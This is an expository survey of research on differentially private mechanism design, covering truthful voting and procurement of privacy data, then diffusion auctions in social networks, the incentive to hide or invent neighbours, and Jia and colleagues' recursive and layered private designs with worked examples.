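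Even a small privacy cost gives a buyer a reason to lie in an auction that is exactly truthful for other buyers. Suppose Ada would give up 0.05 to avoid the publicity of winning. With Huang and Kannan's payments, her best bid is then 0.55 instead of the truthful 0.6. A buyer without privacy concerns would lose only about 0.0003 by lying that much, which is too little to keep Ada honest. Designers therefore try to ensure that even the smallest lie that changes anything loses the buyer more than the privacy it could protect is worth to her.

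Two papers from 2025 offer ways to limit what auction results reveal without putting a value on privacy. Kazan and colleagues relate ε to an observer's beliefs, so a designer can choose ε based on the largest change in belief that people will accept. If a 10% suspicion must never rise above 15%, for example, ε can be at most 0.46. Gao and Tang compare auctions by who learns what. A designer can't use either approach to work out how far buyers would misstate their values to reveal less.

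### Lies that change nothing and lies that cost too much

Chen and colleagues apply this idea to an election between two candidates. The organiser adds noise of scale 2/ε to the first candidate's lead, and that candidate wins if the noisy lead is not negative. She announces only the winner. (The published rule uses a scale of 1/ε, but switching a vote changes the lead by two, so its guarantee is 2ε.)

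For any given draw of the noise, a lie that doesn't change the winner doesn't change the voter's privacy cost either, because that cost depends on the announced result. If the lie does change the winner, the voter loses the benefit of their preferred candidate's victory, and their privacy cost changes by at most 2cε. Honesty is therefore optimal if that victory is worth at least 2cε to the voter. For example, a voter who would pay £100 for the victory and has a privacy price of c = £500 votes honestly at ε = 0.1. At that ε, the number of satisfied voters is only about four below the maximum on average, however many people vote.

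Tying the privacy cost to the result is essential here. In an election that stands at 667 to 333, switching one vote changes the winner with a probability of about three in a billion at ε = 0.1, so a voter gains almost nothing from honesty. If every honest voter paid a flat privacy cost of cε, or £50, and liars paid nothing, everybody would lie. In Chen and colleagues' model, the privacy gain from lying shrinks by the same factor as the benefit of honesty, so the comparison between them stays the same.

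The same argument applies to the hospital if the planner publishes only its location and the possible locations are at least 2cε apart. It fails if she also publishes the counts, because a lie then changes what she publishes even if the hospital doesn't move. Chen and colleagues change Xiao's noise so that it is never negative and has no upper limit, which makes the choice of location differentially private with δ = 0.

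Their private version of VCG, which adds noise to each option's total value and publishes the gaps, has to handle two further problems. People may be indifferent between options, so a lie might cost them nothing. The auctioneer therefore adds a different fraction of a dollar to each total, so that ties are impossible. With N options, any lie that changes the choice then costs at least 1/N dollars. A lie can also change the published gaps without changing the choice. Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of this is at most 2M × e^(ε/N) times the chance that the lie changes the choice, where M is the most that an option can be worth to anyone. With a privacy cost of at most cε for each result, honesty is optimal on average if

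2cε × N × (1 + 2M × e^(ε/N)) ≤ 1.

For two sites and values of up to $10, a privacy price of $1 requires an ε of about 0.012. In 99% of draws, the chosen site's total value is then at most about $20,000 below the best. In a town of 100,000 people who value the better site at $5 on average, that is 4% of the better site's total value. A privacy price of $100 lowers ε to about 0.00012 and raises the maximum shortfall to about $2 million, four times that total. The method suits people who care about the decision at least as much as about their privacy.

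### Rewards for honest answers

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky make a weaker assumption about privacy costs, so they need a stronger incentive for honesty. In one example, a publisher wants to know which of its magazines is the most popular. Each reader names a favourite and receives a free copy of it, and encryption hides which copy each reader received. The publisher announces a winner drawn with the exponential mechanism. A reader who lies gets a copy they enjoy less and reduces their privacy cost by at most cε, where c is their privacy price. If the better copy is worth at least £1 more to each reader and nobody's privacy price is above £10, any ε below 0.1 makes honesty the better choice. With three magazines and ε close to 0.1, the probability that the announced winner has at least 150 fewer votes than the true favourite is about one in 900.

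Some readers may have much higher privacy prices, and no rule can keep everybody honest if these prices have no limit. The publisher therefore sets a threshold and ignores the votes of readers who say their price is above it. These readers may lie, but each can distort the gap between two magazines by at most two votes. The ε guarantee still protects them, and it also covers their stated privacy price, which matters because people with something to hide may put a higher price on privacy.

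As the population grows, the publisher can lower ε and raise the threshold. If privacy prices have a finite variance, about 100 people in a population of a million have a price above 100, ignoring constant factors. Honest reporting is optimal for everyone else.

Most decisions don't come with a free magazine. For these, the same authors use the lottery that occasionally applies a penalising rule, and tighten its condition to

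q × g ≥ (c + 4) × ε,

where q is the chance of the penalising rule, g is the smallest average loss it causes a liar, c is now the threshold for privacy prices, and payoffs range from −1 to 1. If q is 0.2 and g is 0.1, ε can be 0.005 for people with no privacy concerns but only 0.001 if the threshold is 16.

The condition can be very demanding. Nissim and Xiao describe a sale of digital copies with values and prices in steps of 0.01, in which buyers slightly prefer to buy when the price equals their value. Under the penalising rule, a random price falls between a buyer's true value and a false report with a probability of at least 1%, and the buyer then loses at least 0.005, so g is only 0.00005. With a threshold of 2 and q = 10%, ε must be below about 0.00000125. The exponential mechanism's accuracy bound then allows a revenue loss of about 15 million times the top price, so the seller would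 need tens of millions of buyers for the guarantee to be useful.

### Selling access to personal data

All these designs take privacy prices as given, whereas Ghosh and Roth ask people to report theirs. In their model, an analyst wants to know how many of n people have a medical condition. A hospital already holds the answers, so nobody can lie about their health, but people can overstate their privacy price to get a larger payment. The analyst must pay each person at least their privacy cost.

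Buying only from the cheapest sellers would bias the estimate, because people without the condition may care less about secrecy. Ghosh and Roth prove that, whatever method the analyst uses, an accurate private estimate requires buying at least a certain amount of privacy from at least a certain number of people. The problem then becomes a procurement auction for identical units.

Suppose the analyst has a budget of B and ranks people from the lowest to the highest privacy price they state. She buys from the first k and uses their data with ε = 1/(n − k). She chooses the largest k for which the k-th person's cost, their price divided by n − k, is at most B/k. (Nissim and Xiao's summary of this auction multiplies by n − k, which can't be right.) She pays each seller the smaller of B/k and the next person's price divided by n − k. As in a second-price auction, a seller's own report affects whether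 they sell but not how much they are paid.

For example, if 1,000 people have privacy prices of £0.10, £0.20 and so on up to £100, a buyer with a budget of £10,000 gets data from 990 of them at ε = 0.1, paying each £9.91. The estimate misses at most 10 people and has noise of scale 10, so it is within about 21 of the truth two times in three. Ghosh and Roth prove that, up to a constant factor, no auction is more accurate if it must stay within the budget, leave no seller worse off and give nobody a reason to envy another's deal. A second auction fixes the accuracy and minimises the payments.

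Neither auction compensates people for what their stated price reveals. If a patient's privacy price rises sharply after a visit to an oncologist, others could infer a diagnosis from the new price. If the analyst must also pay for this leak, Ghosh and Roth's impossibility result rules out an accurate estimate at any finite cost. Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, extend this result to privacy guarantees with a positive δ and to privacy costs that depend on the actual data instead of the worst case.

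Researchers have found ways around the impossibility by relaxing one assumption or another. Nissim and Xiao describe three of them:

- **Known distributions.** Fleischer and Lyu assume that the analyst knows how costs vary among people with and without the condition. If taking part costs healthy people between £0 and £10, spread evenly, and ill people between £0 and £50, she offers £9 to the healthy and £45 to the ill. Nine in ten of each group accept, so accepting reveals nothing about a person's health.
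- **Offers people can't avoid.** Ligett and Roth let the analyst approach people at random and raise her offer until enough of them accept. Refusing an offer also reveals something, and she doesn't pay for that, so some people end up worse off for having met her.
- **A sensitive answer and a harmless one.** Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao assume that people with the condition value privacy at least as much as people without it. The analyst offers everyone the same amount and buys from those whose privacy price is low enough for it to cover their cost. With £10,000, 1,000 people and ε = 0.1, she pays £10 to everyone whose price is at most £50 per unit of ε. If 30 people have a higher price, the estimate can miss up to 30 cases in addition to the noise.

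## Why buyers hide their neighbours in a network auction

In every sale described so far, the seller knew all the buyers from the start. A seller with only a few contacts can reach more buyers through a diffusion auction. She tells the buyers she knows about the sale, they can invite their neighbours in a social network, and those neighbours can invite theirs. *Mechanism Design in Social Networks* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to model this format.

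In a network auction, a buyer's report has two parts, a value and a list of the neighbours the buyer invites. Buyers can leave neighbours off the list but can't add people they don't know, and nobody can bid without an invitation. A diffusion auction is truthful if each buyer does best by reporting their true value and inviting every neighbour, whatever the others do.

Each friend a buyer invites is also a rival. Suppose Ada values the item at 8, Ben at 10 and Cal at 12. The seller knows Ada and Ben, and only Ada knows Cal. In a second-price auction without Cal, Ben wins and pays 8. If Ada invites Cal, Cal wins and pays 10. The seller earns 2 more, but Ada gets nothing either way. If Ben knew Cal instead, he would lose his whole profit of 2 by inviting him. As *A Truthful Referral Auction Over Networks* (2023) points out, a new bidder in a first- or second-price auction can take the item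 from an existing bidder or raise the price.

### Rewarding buyers who pass the news on

The VCG mechanism, which charges buyers for the loss they impose on others, also works in a network. Without Ada, Cal would never hear of the sale, and the item would go to Ben, giving a welfare of 10. With her, it goes to Cal, giving a welfare of 12. VCG therefore pays Ada the difference, 2. Cal pays 10, so the seller keeps 8, which is what she would have earned in an auction with only Ada and Ben.

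The seller can also do much worse. Li and colleagues describe a line of buyers, each known only to the one before, in which the last buyer values the item at 1 and the others at 0. VCG gives the item to the last buyer for free and pays 1 to each of the others, because the sale depends on each of them. With ten buyers, the seller loses 9.

The information diffusion mechanism, which Li and colleagues designed to avoid such losses, works as follows:

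1. Find the highest bidder, and list in order the buyers whom every chain of invitations from the seller to that bidder must include.
2. Go along the list, starting nearest the seller. The item goes to the first buyer whose bid would be the highest if the next person on the list had not taken part. If there is no such buyer, the highest bidder wins.
3. The winner pays the highest bid that the auction would have attracted without the winner.
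4. Everyone on the list before the winner receives the amount by which their invitations raised the price.

In their example, the seller can reach the highest bidder only through two intermediaries. The second intermediary wins because their bid of 12 would be the highest if the top bidder were absent. They pay 11, which would be the highest bid without them and everyone who depends on them. Without the first intermediary, the highest bid would be 10, so the first intermediary receives 11 − 10 = 1 and the seller keeps 10.

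Li and colleagues prove that this mechanism is truthful and never earns the seller less than a second-price auction among her own contacts. With Ada, Ben and Cal, she earns 10 instead of 8. But Ada's reward is 10 − 10 = 0, because Ben's bid sets the price with or without her. If Ada also knew Dan, who values the item at 11, Cal would pay 11 and Ada would receive 1. The mechanism ensures that buyers don't lose by inviting others, but it often gives them no reason to do so. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* that very few buyers in a typical social network are indispensable links, so few can expect a reward.

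The item can also end up with someone who values it much less than others do. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, four buyers in a line have values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and the seller knows only the first. The information diffusion mechanism gives the first buyer the item for free, so welfare is 0.2 when it could have been 1.

### Why these rewards reveal bids

Jia, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Incentivising Diffusion while Preserving Differential Privacy*, the published version of their 2023 paper, that the information diffusion mechanism can't be differentially private because, like the second-price auction, it always gives the same result for the same reports. Its rewards make it leak even more than a second-price auction. In the example with two intermediaries, someone who sees the price of 11 and the reward of 1 learns two losing bids exactly, 11 and 10.

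A randomised diffusion auction can be differentially private only if every buyer has some chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues designed a random rule for buyers in a line. Each later buyer's chance of winning is the amount by which their bid exceeds the highest earlier bid. The first buyer wins with the remaining probability and receives whatever a later winner pays. In their example, expected welfare rises from 0.2 to 0.72. But the buyer who bids 0.1 has no chance of winning, and would have a 10% chance by bidding 0.3. Since changing one bid can raise a probability from zero to a positive number, the rule isn't ε-differentially private for any ε.

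### How a private draw rewards hiding

The exponential mechanism gives every buyer a chance of winning, which creates a new reason not to invite others. Jia and colleagues show this with a seller and seven buyers, labelled a to g. The seller knows a, b and c, and only b can bring in f, who in turn brings in g. Each buyer's score is their reported value, and their weight in the draw is exp(ε × value). If b hides f, g never hears of the sale either, so the draw has five buyers instead of seven and b has a better chance of winning.

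Buyers a to f have values of 10, 8, 14, 9, 12 and 15. At ε = 0.1, buyer b wins 15.1% of the time if it hides f and less than 11% of the time if it invites f, whatever g's value is.

If Ada, Ben and Cal have the same ε, the weights are e^0.8 = 2.226 for Ada, e^1 = 2.718 for Ben and e^1.2 = 3.320 for Cal. If Ada hides Cal, she wins with probability 2.226 / 4.944 = 0.450. If she invites him, the total weight rises to 8.264 and her probability of winning drops to 0.269.

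In the second-price auction, Ada could not win whether or not Cal came, so she gained nothing by hiding him. The private draw gives every buyer some chance of winning, so every buyer has something to lose by inviting a friend. The loss can be far larger if the friend has many friends. Under a very strict ε, all buyers have nearly equal odds. If the seller knows ten buyers and one of them brings in a chain of 990 more people, that buyer's chance of winning falls from about 10% to about 0.1%.

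Under this draw, a buyer can also gain by inventing neighbours. Zhang and colleagues call taking part under several identities a Sybil attack. If Ada hides Cal and enters a fictitious neighbour who also bids 8, her two identities together win 62% of the time. Jia and colleagues rule this out in their model by assuming that buyers can report only real neighbours.

### Why the integral payment doesn't help

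The integral payment makes honest bidding optimal under the exponential mechanism, so it is natural to hope that it also makes inviting worthwhile. It doesn't. With that payment, an honest buyer's expected payoff is the area under the curve of their winning chances, from a bid of 0 up to their value. For Ada this comes to

(1/ε) × ln((e^(8ε) + K) / (1 + K)),

where K is the total weight of her rivals. When she hides Cal, K is 2.718 and her payoff is 2.85. When she invites him, K is 6.038 and her payoff is 1.61. An invitation costs her 44% of what she could expect to gain.

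She also pays more if she wins. If the auctioneer charges her only when she wins, the integral payment is 1.67 with Cal hidden and 2.04 with Cal in the draw, because more of her chance of winning then depends on bidding high.

The payment makes 8 Ada's best bid only for a fixed set of rivals, but her list of neighbours changes who takes part. A new rival lowers her chance of winning at every possible bid, which shrinks the area under the curve. Changing her bid can't make up for this, because no bid gets her more than 1.61 once Cal takes part.

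When the seller knows all the buyers, none of them can affect who competes, so a rule that makes honest bidding each buyer's best choice is enough. In a network, the seller must also compare Ada's best payoff if she reveals Cal with her best payoff if she hides him.

Stricter privacy makes the problem worse. Because Jia and colleagues don't divide the exponent by 2Δ, the privacy guarantee for the winner's identity is ε times the range of possible bids. The table assumes bids range from 0 to 20.

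| ε in the exponent | Privacy guarantee | Ada's chance, Cal hidden | Ada's chance, Cal invited | Payoff, Cal hidden | Payoff, Cal invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 49.5% | 32.7% | 3.88 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 45.0% | 26.9% | 2.85 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 20 | 11.9% | 1.6% | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Ada gains 0.11 by hiding Cal when there is practically no privacy, and 1.34 under the strictest privacy setting. McSherry and Talwar's cap on the gain from lying, which shrinks with ε, doesn't apply here. It relies on a limit on how much one report can change the probability of any outcome, and Ada's silence lowers the probability that Cal wins from 40% to zero. Jia and colleagues count two sets of reports as adjacent only if they differ in one buyer's value, so their guarantee doesn't limit the effect of a list of neighbours.

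### The condition that value payments miss

*Incentive-Compatible Diffusion Auctions* (Li, Hao and Zhao, 2020) gives the exact conditions a payment rule must meet for buyers in a network to report truthfully when the allocation isn't random. It splits each buyer's payment into the amount due on winning and the amount due on losing. As in an ordinary auction, a higher bid must never turn a winner into a loser, and neither amount may depend on the buyer's own bid. The difference between the two amounts must equal the lowest bid that would win, given the neighbours the buyer has invited. The network adds the condition that neither amount may rise when the buyer invites more people.

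Ordinary truthful auctions charge losers nothing, so the winner has to pay the lowest bid that would still win. If Ben knew Cal, that bid in a second-price auction would be 8 for Ben with Cal hidden and 12 with Cal invited. Inviting Cal would raise the price, which breaks the new condition.

The seller can remove the incentive to hide neighbours by paying losers. Li, Hao and Zhao show that, when inviting fewer people makes it easier to win, the seller earns most by charging the winner the lowest bid that would have won with nobody invited. Each loser receives the amount by which their invitations raised the bid they needed to win. Ada needs to bid 10 to win without Cal and 12 with him, so she receives 2 if she loses. If the item always goes to the highest bidder, these are the VCG payments. They can lose the seller money even though they are the seller's best option, so no truthful and individually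 rational diffusion auction can always sell to the highest bidder and never make a loss.

Some designers have checked only how their auction treats bids and missed that buyers can gain by hiding neighbours. *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examines a published auction for several identical items in which a higher bid never hurts a buyer's chance of winning. In an example with six potential buyers and three items, one buyer gets nothing after inviting a neighbour, but wins an item at a price of 6 and is better off if the neighbour is kept out. Guo and colleagues trace the failure to a price that rises with the number of invitations.

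*Optimal Referral Auction Design* (Bhattacharyya, Dave and colleagues, 2024) characterises truthful network auctions with random allocations, which privacy requires. The characterisation is similar to the one for ordinary auctions.

### Buying the invitation

The integral payment formula allows an extra amount that doesn't depend on the buyer's bid, which the seller could use to pay Ada a bonus for inviting Cal. A bonus of 1.24 would cover Ada's loss, but it would be too small if she had a higher value, since a buyer with more to gain from winning also loses more from a new rival. Because the bonus can't depend on her bid, it has to cover her loss at every value she might have. If values can go up to 20, it must be at least 3.54.

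With all three buyers in the draw, the seller's expected revenue at ε = 0.1 is 3.03, so paying this bonus would leave her with a loss of 0.51. Even if she knew Ada's value and could pay a bonus of exactly 1.24, she would keep 1.79, which is less than the 1.98 she would earn without Cal.

She can instead change who is likely to win. *Optimal Mechanism Design with Referral* studies a seller who wants one buyer to refer another and ranks buyers by virtual value, a measure of what each adds to expected revenue. The best rule lowers the existing buyer's virtual value if the buyer claims to know nobody and raises it after a referral. It adds a fixed bonus only where these adjustments aren't enough. The two private auctions by Jia and colleagues also change buyers' chances of winning instead of paying for invitations, although the referral paper doesn't address privacy.

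### What the seller loses when Cal stays out

In a second-price auction, Cal's absence cuts the seller's revenue from 10 to 8. Under the private draw with integral payments, it cuts revenue by about a third, from 3.03 to 1.98, and expected welfare from 10.26 to 9.10. The seller also loses everyone Cal might have invited.

*Approximate Revenue Maximization for Diffusion Auctions* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) starts from Bulow and Klemperer's theorem that, when buyers' values come from the same distribution, a second-price auction with one more bidder earns more than the best possible auction without that bidder. For example, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second-price auction with two bidders earns 0.33 on average. The best minimum price raises this to 0.42, but a third bidder raises it to 0.50 without any minimum price.

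The theorem doesn't hold for a private draw, where an extra bidder can lower both welfare and revenue. If Cal valued the item at 2 instead of 12, inviting him to a second-price auction would change nothing. Under the private draw at ε = 0.1, he would win 20% of the time, and expected welfare would fall from 9.10 to 7.69 and revenue from 1.98 to 1.84. A seller who uses a private draw therefore gains from invitations only if the new bidders value the item highly enough, and she can't know that before they bid.

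## Two private auctions that remove the reason to hide neighbours

An ordinary private draw puts all buyers in one pool, so Ada lowers her own odds by inviting Cal. Jia and colleagues keep the draw but split the pool, so that buyers never compete with the people they invite. Their recursive design divides the chance of winning among branches of the network, and their layered design divides it by distance from the seller. Both designs have four steps:

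1. Build the invitation tree from the reported lists of neighbours.
2. Divide the chance of winning among the parts of the tree, and then among the buyers in each part.
3. Draw the winner.
4. Charge the winner the integral payment.

In the invitation tree, each buyer sits directly below the nearest person whom every chain of invitations to that buyer must pass through. Ada and Ben sit directly below the seller, and Cal sits directly below Ada. If Ben also knew Cal, neither Ada nor Ben alone could keep Cal out, so Cal would sit directly below the seller.

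### Dividing the chance by branch

In the recursive design, each buyer has the same weight as in the ordinary draw. A branch consists of a buyer and everyone below that buyer in the tree. Each person i in the tree passes down a share S(i), which is the chance of i's whole branch minus i's own chance of winning. The seller can't win, so she passes down 1. For each buyer j directly below i, the design sets

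chance of j's branch = S(i) × (weight of j's branch) ÷ (weight of everyone below i),

j's own chance = S(i) × (weight of j) ÷ (weight of everyone below i, leaving out those below j).

The same calculation then runs for the people below j, and so on down the tree.

With values of 8, 10 and 12 and ε = 0.1, the weights are 2.226 for Ada, 2.718 for Ben and 3.320 for Cal. Ada's branch contains Ada and Cal, so its chance is 5.546 / 8.264 = 0.671. Ada's own chance is calculated without Cal's weight, so it is 2.226 / 4.944 = 0.450. Cal gets the difference, 0.671 − 0.450 = 0.221. Ben has nobody below him, so his chance is 2.718 / 8.264 = 0.329.

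Ada's chance of winning is the same as if Cal had never heard of the sale. Cal's chance comes entirely out of Ben's, which would be 55% without Cal.

### Why inviting never lowers a buyer's payoff

An honest buyer's expected payoff is the area under the curve of their chance of winning at each bid, so inviting a neighbour can't hurt the buyer if it never lowers that chance.

A buyer's own chance is the share passed down from the person above, multiplied by a fraction that leaves out everyone below the buyer. Invitations don't affect the fraction. They can affect the share. Suppose the person above has weight w, everyone below that person has a combined weight of D, and everyone else below the next person up has a combined weight of Y. The person above then passes down a fraction

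D × Y ÷ ((w + D + Y) × (w + Y))

of the share they receive. This fraction rises with D, and a new invitation adds to D. The same holds at every level up to the seller, whose share is always 1. Inviting a neighbour therefore leaves a buyer's chance the same or raises it.

Combining a false bid with a hidden neighbour doesn't help either. For any list of neighbours, the integral payment makes the true value the best bid, and with that bid the full list is at least as good as any shorter one.

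Ada is directly below the seller, so her share is fixed at 1 and her expected payoff is 2.85 whether or not she invites Cal. Buyers further down can gain by inviting others. If Cal invites Dan, who values the item at 11 and whom nobody else knows, Cal's chance rises from 22.1% to 30.9%, while Ben's falls from 32.9% to 24.1%.

Dan cannot win, because he is below Cal, who is the only person directly below Ada. This makes Y zero for Cal, so Cal passes nothing down to Dan. In Jia and colleagues' seven-buyer example, buyer g is in the same position and cannot win at any bid. If the seller knows only one buyer, that buyer is certain to win.

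### Dividing the chance by distance

The layered design groups buyers by their distance from the seller and fixes each layer's share of the chance in advance, for example 1/2 for the first layer, 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for the third. The general form is (a − 1)/a^d for layer d, where a is any number above 1. Within a layer, the exponential mechanism divides the share:

buyer's chance = layer's share × (buyer's weight) ÷ (weight of everyone in the layer).

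Ada and Ben split the first layer's share of 1/2, with chances of 0.225 and 0.275. Cal is alone in the second layer and gets its whole share of 0.25. The remaining 0.25 belongs to deeper layers, which are empty, so the item goes unsold with that probability. The seller can't give this share to the occupied layers, because Ada could then double the first layer's share from 1/2 to 1 by leaving the second layer empty.

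The people a buyer invites are always in a later layer, so inviting them changes neither the buyer's layer nor the rivals in it. Buyers therefore never gain or lose by inviting anyone. Guo and colleagues call such an auction "degenerated", and it gives buyers no reason to spend time passing on the news.

The argument requires measuring distance by the shortest chain of invitations, although Jia and colleagues describe the layers as levels of the invitation tree. Suppose Ada and Ben both know Dan, and Cal is not involved. If only Ben invites Dan, Dan is on the second level of the tree. If Ada invites him too, he no longer depends on a single buyer for his invitation, so he moves up to the first level and competes with her, which lowers her chance from 22.5% to 14.0%. By the shortest chain, Dan is two steps from the seller in both cases, and Ada's chance doesn't change. The recursive design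 avoids this problem because Dan's weight counts against Ada's in the same way wherever he sits outside her branch.

The table compares both designs with ordinary private draws at ε = 0.1.

| Auction | Ada | Ben | Cal | No sale | Expected welfare | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private draw, Cal not invited | 0.450 | 0.550 | – | 0 | 9.10 | 1.98 |
| Private draw, all three | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.402 | 0 | 10.26 | 3.03 |
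| Recursive design | 0.450 | 0.329 | 0.221 | 0 | 9.54 | 2.55 |
| Layered design | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 7.55 | 0.99 |

The ordinary draw with all three buyers is best for the seller, but Ada has a reason to prevent it. The recursive design recovers about half of what the seller loses when Cal stays away. Here the layered design is worse for the seller than ignoring the network. It assigns half of the chance of winning to layers beyond the first, and Cal pays nothing when he wins, because his chance of winning is 0.25 whatever he bids.

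### How private the two designs are

The layered design is (ε × Δ)-differentially private, where Δ is the sensitivity of the score. A changed bid affects only the probabilities within one layer, where the usual argument for the exponential mechanism applies.

In the recursive design, the chance that a buyer d levels down wins is a product of d fractions, and one bid can affect all of them. Jia and colleagues prove a privacy guarantee of ε × Δ × the depth of the tree. If bids range from 0 to 20 and ε is 0.1, the layered design has a guarantee of 2. The recursive design has a guarantee of 4, because the tree with Ada, Ben and Cal has two levels.

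Privacy does weaken with depth. If Ben and Cal both bid 0, Ada can cut Cal's chance of winning from 16.7% to 1.3% by raising her bid from 0 to 20. That is a factor of 13, whereas a privacy guarantee of 2 would allow at most 7.4. This case is also a counterexample to one step in the published proof, which limits each fraction's change to a factor of e^(εΔ). Ada's weight appears twice in the fraction she passes down, so her bid can change that fraction by up to the square of that factor. The theorem still holds because this affects only winners at least two levels down, for whom the bound already allows the square.

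To give the recursive design a guarantee of 2, the seller would have to halve ε to 0.05. Its expected welfare would then be 9.44, still well above the layered design's 7.55. With a deep tree, the layered design can have the higher expected welfare, since the seller has to divide ε by the number of levels in the recursive design.

### What the experiments found

Jia and colleagues simulated both designs on three real networks: friendships on the pet site Hamsterster (1,858 people), a sample of Facebook (4,039) and emails within an institution (1,005). They picked a seller at random and gave buyers artificial values, drawn from either a uniform distribution between 0 and 100 or a normal distribution with a mean of 50. In a further test, buyers' values moved towards those of their neighbours over five rounds. They ran each setting 5,000 times.

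The benchmark was an ordinary exponential draw among everyone in the network, assuming the seller knew them all. The recursive design's average welfare was always within 2.62% of the benchmark's, and on the Facebook and email networks the two were sometimes indistinguishable. The layered design did worse, partly because it sometimes left the item unsold. A private draw among only the seller's own neighbours did worst, unlike in the example with Ada, Ben and Cal.

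The recursive result probably depends heavily on how connected these networks are. When most people can hear of the sale through several friends, few buyers are needed for anyone else to hear of it, and most of the tree sits directly below the seller. In a completely flat tree, the recursive design is the same as the benchmark draw. A sparse network, or one in which a few people control access to many others, would be a harder test.

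Jia and colleagues describe the benchmark as the best that any private diffusion auction can do, which isn't always true. If Cal valued the item at 2 instead of 12, the benchmark's expected welfare would be 7.69 at ε = 0.1. A layered design with a = 10 gives the first layer a 90% chance of winning and the second a 9% chance, so its expected welfare would be 8.37 with the same privacy guarantee. It does better because it gives a distant buyer with a low value little chance of winning.

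The best a for the layered design depends on which layer contains the highest value. Of the four settings tested, 1.5 and 2 worked best on Hamsterster, where the highest value was in the fourth layer, and 2 and 3 worked best on the other two networks, where it was in the third and second layers. A seller has to choose a before she knows which layer it is in. With four layers, the item goes unsold 41% of the time at a = 1.25, 6% at a = 2 and 1% at a = 3.

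The layered design guarantees welfare of at least the last layer's share times the benchmark. With four layers and a = 2, that is only 1/16 of the benchmark. Setting a to 4/3 gives the best guarantee for four layers, about 10.5% of the benchmark.

### The privacy level behind the results

The experiments used values of ε from 0.01 to 0.3 per unit of value, and a bid between 0 and 100 can change a score by 100. On a tree with four levels, the recursive design's actual ε is therefore 0.01 × 100 × 4 = 4 at the strictest setting and 120 at the loosest. An ε of 4 lets an observer's belief rise from 50% to 98%, and an ε of 120 gives practically no protection. Normally distributed values have no maximum, so the seller would need to cap bids to have any guarantee.

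At a loose setting such as ε = 0.3, naming the winner shows that the winning bid was almost certainly near the top. Among buyers directly below the seller in a large crowd, one who bids 100 is about 3.3 million times as likely to win as one who bids 50.

For a guarantee of 1 on the same tree, the recursive design needs an ε of 0.0025, which gives the highest possible bid only 1.28 times the weight of a bid of 0. In an ordinary draw with these weights from a large crowd whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the winner's average value is 52, compared with 50 for a winner picked uniformly at random. The layered design can use an ε of 0.01, which gives an average of 58 within a large layer, but it still sometimes leaves the item unsold.

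Jia and colleagues also found that, at equal privacy guarantees, the recursive design had higher welfare when the guarantee was loose, and the layered design did when it was strict. The layered design therefore gives higher welfare for a seller who wants meaningful privacy, though neither design does much better than chance at that level.

### Payments and lists of neighbours

The privacy proofs cover who wins but not the integral payment, which leaks other people's bids to the winner, as it does in an ordinary private sale. In the layered design, the payment also reveals something about the network. If Cal bids more than 0, wins and pays nothing, he knows that nobody else is at his distance from the seller.

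The proofs also cover only the privacy of buyers' values, not of their neighbour lists. If Cal wins, everyone learns that somebody invited him, and anyone who knows that only Ada could have invited him learns that she did. A private sale of medicine could reveal who knows whom in a group of patients. Jia and colleagues leave protecting neighbour lists to future work.

Ordinary ε-differential privacy can't provide that protection if the auctioneer announces the winner, because Cal can win only if Ada lists him. An (ε, δ) guarantee would need δ to be at least Cal's chance of winning, which is 0.22 in the recursive design and 0.25 in the layered one. In a network of thousands, one person's chance of winning may be tiny, but a buyer who brings in a large branch can still change the result with high probability. Protecting the lists would probably mean hiding the winner's name from most people.

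*A Differentially Private Auction Mechanism in Online Social Networks* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2021) combined privacy with diffusion auctions, although Jia and colleagues later wrote that no earlier study had focused on privacy in these auctions.

### What Ada gains by inventing neighbours

Both designs assume that buyers don't invent neighbours, but a buyer can open a second online account in a minute. So Ada can hide Cal and enter an invented friend in his place.

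In the recursive design, an invented neighbour who bids 8 has a 17% chance of winning, and Ada's chance stays at 45%. If the invented neighbour wins, Ada pays only the integral payment, which is less than the item is worth to her, so her expected payoff rises from 2.85 to 3.88. Inventing a copy of Cal who bids 12 is slightly less profitable, at 3.78, because the payment is higher.

In the layered design, an invented neighbour is alone in the second layer, so it wins a quarter of the time and pays nothing. If that neighbour invites another invented buyer, who invites a third, Ada also collects the shares of all the deeper layers.

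| What Ada does | Ordinary private draw | Recursive design | Layered design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites Cal | 1.61 | 2.85 | 1.42 |
| Hides Cal | 2.85 | 2.85 | 1.42 |
| Hides Cal, invents one neighbour | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Hides Cal, invents ten neighbours | 5.07 | 5.38 | 5.42 |

Each figure is Ada's expected payoff when all her identities bid 8. The ten invented neighbours are all directly below her in the recursive design and form a chain in the layered one. With these ten, Ada's chance of winning in the recursive design is 90%, and Ben's falls to 10%.

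Inventing neighbours also brings back the reason to hide real ones. If Ada invents one neighbour and also invites Cal, Cal and the invented neighbour compete for the same share, and her payoff in the recursive design is 3.53 instead of the 3.88 she would get by hiding Cal.

If Ada invites him honestly, Cal can do even better by inventing invitees. Since he is her only child in the tree, the people he invents can never win, and so never pay, but each one adds weight to his branch. As he adds more, his chance of winning rises from 22% towards 55%. His bid has less and less effect on that chance, so his payment falls towards zero. His expected payoff rises from 1.81 towards 6.60.

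This weakness is hard to avoid in a lottery. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (2024) proves that, for a single item, the second-price auction is the only truthful rule that treats buyers alike, always sells the item and gives nobody a reason to use false identities. A private auction can't be a second-price auction, so it has to give up one of these properties. The simplest solution is to run the exponential mechanism only among the seller's neighbours, whose identities she knows. That auction is private and safe from false identities, but it never reaches Cal.

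### Auctions that resist invented neighbours

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks*, designed the first diffusion auctions that withstand such attacks while still selling beyond the seller's neighbours. They start from the fact that only the person who invented a buyer, or another invented buyer, can invite that buyer, so every chain of invitations to an invented buyer must pass through the inventor. A buyer whom the seller can reach by two separate routes through genuine people must therefore be real.

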